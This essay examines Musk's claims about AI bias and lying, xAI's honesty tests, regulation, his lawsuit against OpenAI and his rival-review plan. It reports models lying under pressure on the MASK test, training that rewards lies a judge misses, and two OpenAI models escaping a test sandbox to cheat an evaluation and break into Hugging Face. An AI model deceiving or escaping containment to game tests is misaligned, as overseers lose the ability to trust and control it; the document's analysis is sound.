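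But Musk may not want balance. In 2026, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, he promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED" and as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered "No". Musk's evidence was a set of screenshots comparing Grok with other chatbots, the same kind of evidence as the Trump poem.

### Bias, refusal, error and lying

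Musk also claims that making an AI politically acceptable teaches it to lie, a more serious charge than bias. He was already saying this in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, when he wrote on Twitter that the danger of training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that developers were training AI to lie, and proposed an alternative called TruthGPT, "a maximum truth-seeking AI". He made much the same argument in February 2026, using HAL as his example in the interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

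Most complaints about chatbots concern withheld answers, bias or errors rather than lies. When ChatGPT declined to write about Trump, it withheld something but made no false claim about him. When Brookings asked whether Biden and Trump were good presidents, ChatGPT professed neutrality both times but listed accomplishments only for Biden. That is bias, even if every accomplishment listed was true. ChatGPT made an error when it gave Semafor four different names for the record holder in racing across the English Channel on foot. In a Forum AI study, nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one error, Bloomberg Government reported in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

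A model lies only if it asserts something it internally represents as false. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses nearly the same definition: "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true".

Political training could produce lies in this sense. If a model has learned from its data that an awkward statistic is correct, but raters mark it down for saying so, denying the statistic will score better than reporting it, and training will make denials more likely. The model might then lie about other subjects too, since GPT-4o began giving malicious answers on other subjects after Wang and colleagues trained it on wrong answers about cars or medicine.

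Training a model to lie requires a fact for it to deny, and many political questions depend mainly on values. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* makes this point about its own 30 topics. A chatbot that says the death penalty should be abolished may be biased, but it isn't misstating a fact. Raters can also reward a model for presenting both sides or admitting that it doesn't know, and neither is a lie.

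xAI's own experience also counts somewhat against Musk. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards to make the model more politically objective on controversial questions, and adds that they stopped it from being too sycophantic. So at Musk's own company, training a model's political behavior apparently made it less inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear.

### How honest the models are

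MASK, a test of whether AI models lie, has 1,000 questions. The tester first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that rewards a different answer. For example, the model might describe a phone as faulty and then have to play a salesperson for it. Saying that the phone works perfectly would then count as a lie, but it would only be a mistake if the model had believed that all along.

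xAI adopted MASK for its safety policy and set a limit of 50 percent on lies. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. The company answered that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the result was no serious concern. That's a weak excuse, because a programmer also needs to know whether the code really works.

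xAI has trained later models directly against lying. According to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a second AI judges how bad the model's behavior is, and worse behavior earns a lower reward. This is sensible, though it also rewards any lie that the judge fails to detect. The company has continued to test for lies, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a version of the MASK test called MASK-Rectified.

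The honesty that MASK tests is a more modest goal than the truth-seeking Musk promises. A model that believed the earth was flat would pass, as long as it never said otherwise under pressure. To train a model to seek truth, a company also needs a way to decide what is true, which is usually what people dispute on political questions. When Grok looked up Musk's opinions, it was using its owner's views to settle such questions.

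To test Musk's claim directly, researchers would take two copies of one model, train only one to be politically acceptable, and compare how often they lie. Comparing different companies' models is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways. But Grok Code Fast 1 came from a company whose founder set out to avoid political correctness, and it still lied more often than not on MASK, so political correctness can't be the only cause of dishonesty in models.

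## Regulation, OpenAI and what Musk did next

Musk didn't tell Rogan who should carry out the regulatory oversight he suggested, or what they should be able to forbid. The pause letter he had signed seven months earlier, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was much more specific. Besides the six-month halt, the institute wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems, outside audits, and legal liability for harm. It also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't stop voluntarily.

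### The pause letter and xAI

The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, but he didn't announce the company until July. One could easily conclude that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up. The terms would have suited him, because the letter asked for a six-month pause only on models stronger than GPT-4, and xAI could have complied without delaying its own work. It had no model at the time, and its first, released in November after the pause would have ended, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account.

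Musk gave his own explanation in July 2026 to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He said that he had stayed out of AI for a long time, then created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic had spun out of OpenAI. In his account, both companies sped up AI, which he hadn't intended, and since "all roads lead to acceleration", he could either be sad about it or join in. This fits what he told Rogan, that he never expected anybody to pause, and his warnings about AI since at least 2014, when he ran no AI company.

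Both explanations can be true. Someone who thinks a race is unstoppable has a reason to enter it and, once in it, to want the leaders slowed down. But people who saw Musk's name on the letter in March could not have known he had just registered a competitor. When Minton Beddoes brought the letter up, Musk played down his part, calling himself one of about 500 signatories. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, and he was among the most famous.

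### A referee at Bletchley Park

Musk was a little more definite at Bletchley Park than he had been with Rogan. On 1 November he told reporters that he wanted a "third-party referee" who could watch the leading AI companies and sound the alarm. The next day, on stage with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, he said that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). He also praised Sunak for inviting China, and said he had discussed AI safety on a visit there earlier in the year.

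At the summit, 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, though none of these measures gave any government the power to stop a release.

In his later proposals, Musk is still alarmed about AI, but he has mostly dropped the idea of a regulator that, like a football referee, has no stake in the outcome and can punish those who break the rules.

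### The case against OpenAI

Musk was criticizing OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In the February 2023 post about a "closed source, maximum-profit company", he also said he chose the name "Open" because the company was meant to be open source.

Much of this was accurate. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019, had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, and no longer published its best models for anyone to download. But Microsoft had less control than Musk suggested. Less than three weeks after the Rogan episode, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft. He returned within days, with Microsoft's support.

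OpenAI published its reply in March 2024, along with some of Musk's old emails. By its account, Musk agreed in late 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk had replied "Yup" in January 2016 when Ilya Sutskever, then the research director, wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

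These emails make it hard to believe that Musk objected to profit or secrecy as such, and they suggest that he cared a good deal about who was in charge. They don't show that he agreed to the company OpenAI became, and he could consistently accept a modest for-profit arm and object to an enormous one. The history of his own company, xAI, doesn't help his case. It began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated duty to society, and gave up that status in 2024 while Musk was suing OpenAI over its mission.

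Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board rejected the offer. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though on Twitter in 2023 he had said the figure was about $100 million. He accused Altman and his deputy of pursuing profit without his knowledge, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Altman and the other cofounders said Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS.

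On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, those limits ruled out a breach claim based on anything he knew about before August 2021, and an unjust enrichment claim based on anything he knew about before August 2022. Musk had posted about Microsoft capturing OpenAI in 2020, so the jury's speed is not very surprising.

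The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His appeal looks unlikely to succeed because appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings that are well supported by evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge considered the missed deadline a question of fact and saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

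### Laws and safety policies since 2024

The best evidence that Musk meant what he said about regulation is his support for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk wrote on X in August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

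The bill Musk supported could have burdened his own company. xAI was then starting up a data center in Memphis with about 100,000 AI chips, and the models it planned to train there would very likely have fallen under the law. It is therefore unlikely that he supported the bill only to hamper his larger rivals, although a cynic could argue that it would have burdened them first.

His company has been more selective about regulation since then. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI but refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. It also asked a federal court to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. The district court refused, and California has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.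 Supporting safety tests is compatible with opposing public disclosure of training data, but Musk's main worry on Rogan's show was values that enter an AI unnoticed through its training, and outsiders can hardly look for those without knowing what data was used.

xAI published a draft of its own safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and delivered it in August. The framework deals with misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and with loss of control. For misuse, xAI set itself the limit that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. For loss of control it relied largely on MASK, the lying test that its coding model soon failed. A low score on MASK would not be very reassuring anyway, because an AI can be honest about its aims and still refuse to let anyone turn it off.

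The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, grades AI companies on safety and gave xAI a D in both July and December 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly, and one of them called it reckless. xAI published a model card the following month. The criticism may or may not have caused this, but the episode was a small, informal example of what Musk would propose a year later.

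### Rivals as reviewers

Musk set out the proposal in the *Economist* interview. He had discussed it for a few hours with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was about to publish a plan for an industry body, backed by the US government, that would test AI models. Musk wanted something quicker. Under his proposal, the heads of the leading AI companies would hold a call every week or every few weeks about safety and security. Before any company released a model far more capable than the existing ones, its competitors would have a week or two to test it. They would do so through an API, which would let them send the model requests and read its answers without receiving the model itself.

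A competitor that found something dangerous would tell the developer, who could fix it. If the developer did nothing, the competitor would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release. The Economist's article on the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, notes that he wanted Chinese companies included.

In September 2026 Musk repeated the idea at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a shared "test harness", a set of safety tests that the companies would run on each other's models. Musk described the current practice of companies testing their own models as "grading your own homework".

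He argued for using competitors because they understand the technology and want to find faults. A company gains when a rival's release is delayed, so it won't keep quiet about a danger. He doubted that someone in government "who doesn't have a deep technical understanding" could judge a new model. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities. He said Amazon spotted the risk and called the White House.

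The example doesn't show that rivals would police each other well, because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. It had money to lose from a delay, which makes its warning more believable. Musk was also too dismissive of governments. The institute that Britain set up at the Bletchley summit hired specialists, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

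The incentive he relies on could also produce false alarms. If a company can delay a competitor by a month with a false alarm and face no penalty, every release will attract objections, and the government will learn little from them. Over time, the companies might instead start letting each other's models through, because each will have its next model reviewed by the competitors it has just obstructed. A regular call among competitors about which products to delay would also make it easier for them to collude on other things, and antitrust lawyers would probably object.

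Minton Beddoes asked whether Altman would suspect Musk of wanting to steal OpenAI's ideas. Musk answered that a week of testing is not the same as handing over the AI. That is true, but a company can still collect answers from a rival's model and train its own model on them, as Musk has admitted xAI did to some extent with OpenAI's. The two companies had also just been in court over trade secrets. In June 2026, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers to steal them. Capping the number of requests would make copying harder, but it would also limit the testing.

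Still, such exchanges are possible. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results, although the public could already use those models. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that six large companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but not their unreleased models. xAI isn't a member, and joining would be an obvious first step if Musk wanted to start quickly.

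The reviewers could not block anything. Musk compared his plan to the Motion Picture Association, through which the film industry rates its own movies. But the people who assign those ratings are parents from outside the industry, not executives of rival studios, and a distributor outside the association can release a film without a rating. If an AI company ignored its reviewers, the government would have to act. Musk said governments should have the power to limit a release, which makes his plan stronger than pure self-regulation. In the United States, however, an executive order of June 2026 only asks companies to give the government early access to their models. SB 1047 would have written safety duties into law in advance and used auditors who were not selling models of their own.

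A review just before release can also come too late. In July 2026, a day or so after Musk recorded his interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Competitors with two weeks' access before a launch would have seen those models only after the break-in.

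### Losing control and building it first

By 2026 Musk no longer expected any such arrangement to keep people in charge for long. He told Minton Beddoes that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself, and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He said people can try to give AI good values. He sometimes thinks that if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thinks the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone.

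She reminded him of his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation and asked if he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. He answered, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." Two months later, at the All-In Summit, he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10 percent chance of human extinction while asking investors how many shares they would like. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported the remark in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). The joke is fair, but SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had also sold shares to the public that summer.

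In August 2026 Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said that AI will inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX must therefore build it before other companies do. Landymore (2026) reports this in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, citing the technology site The Information, and objects that it makes no difference who builds AI first if nobody can control it.

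The argument makes sense if an AI keeps the values its makers gave it after they lose control of it. Parents don't control their grown children, but it still matters who brought them up. Musk's remarks to *The Economist* about good values suggest he had this in mind. He would then need to show that his company is better than others at giving an AI lasting values, and the fact that its AI praised Hitler in 2025 counts against that. Every other developer can use the same reasoning to justify going faster. Musk tried this before with OpenAI, and by his own account it sped up the race.
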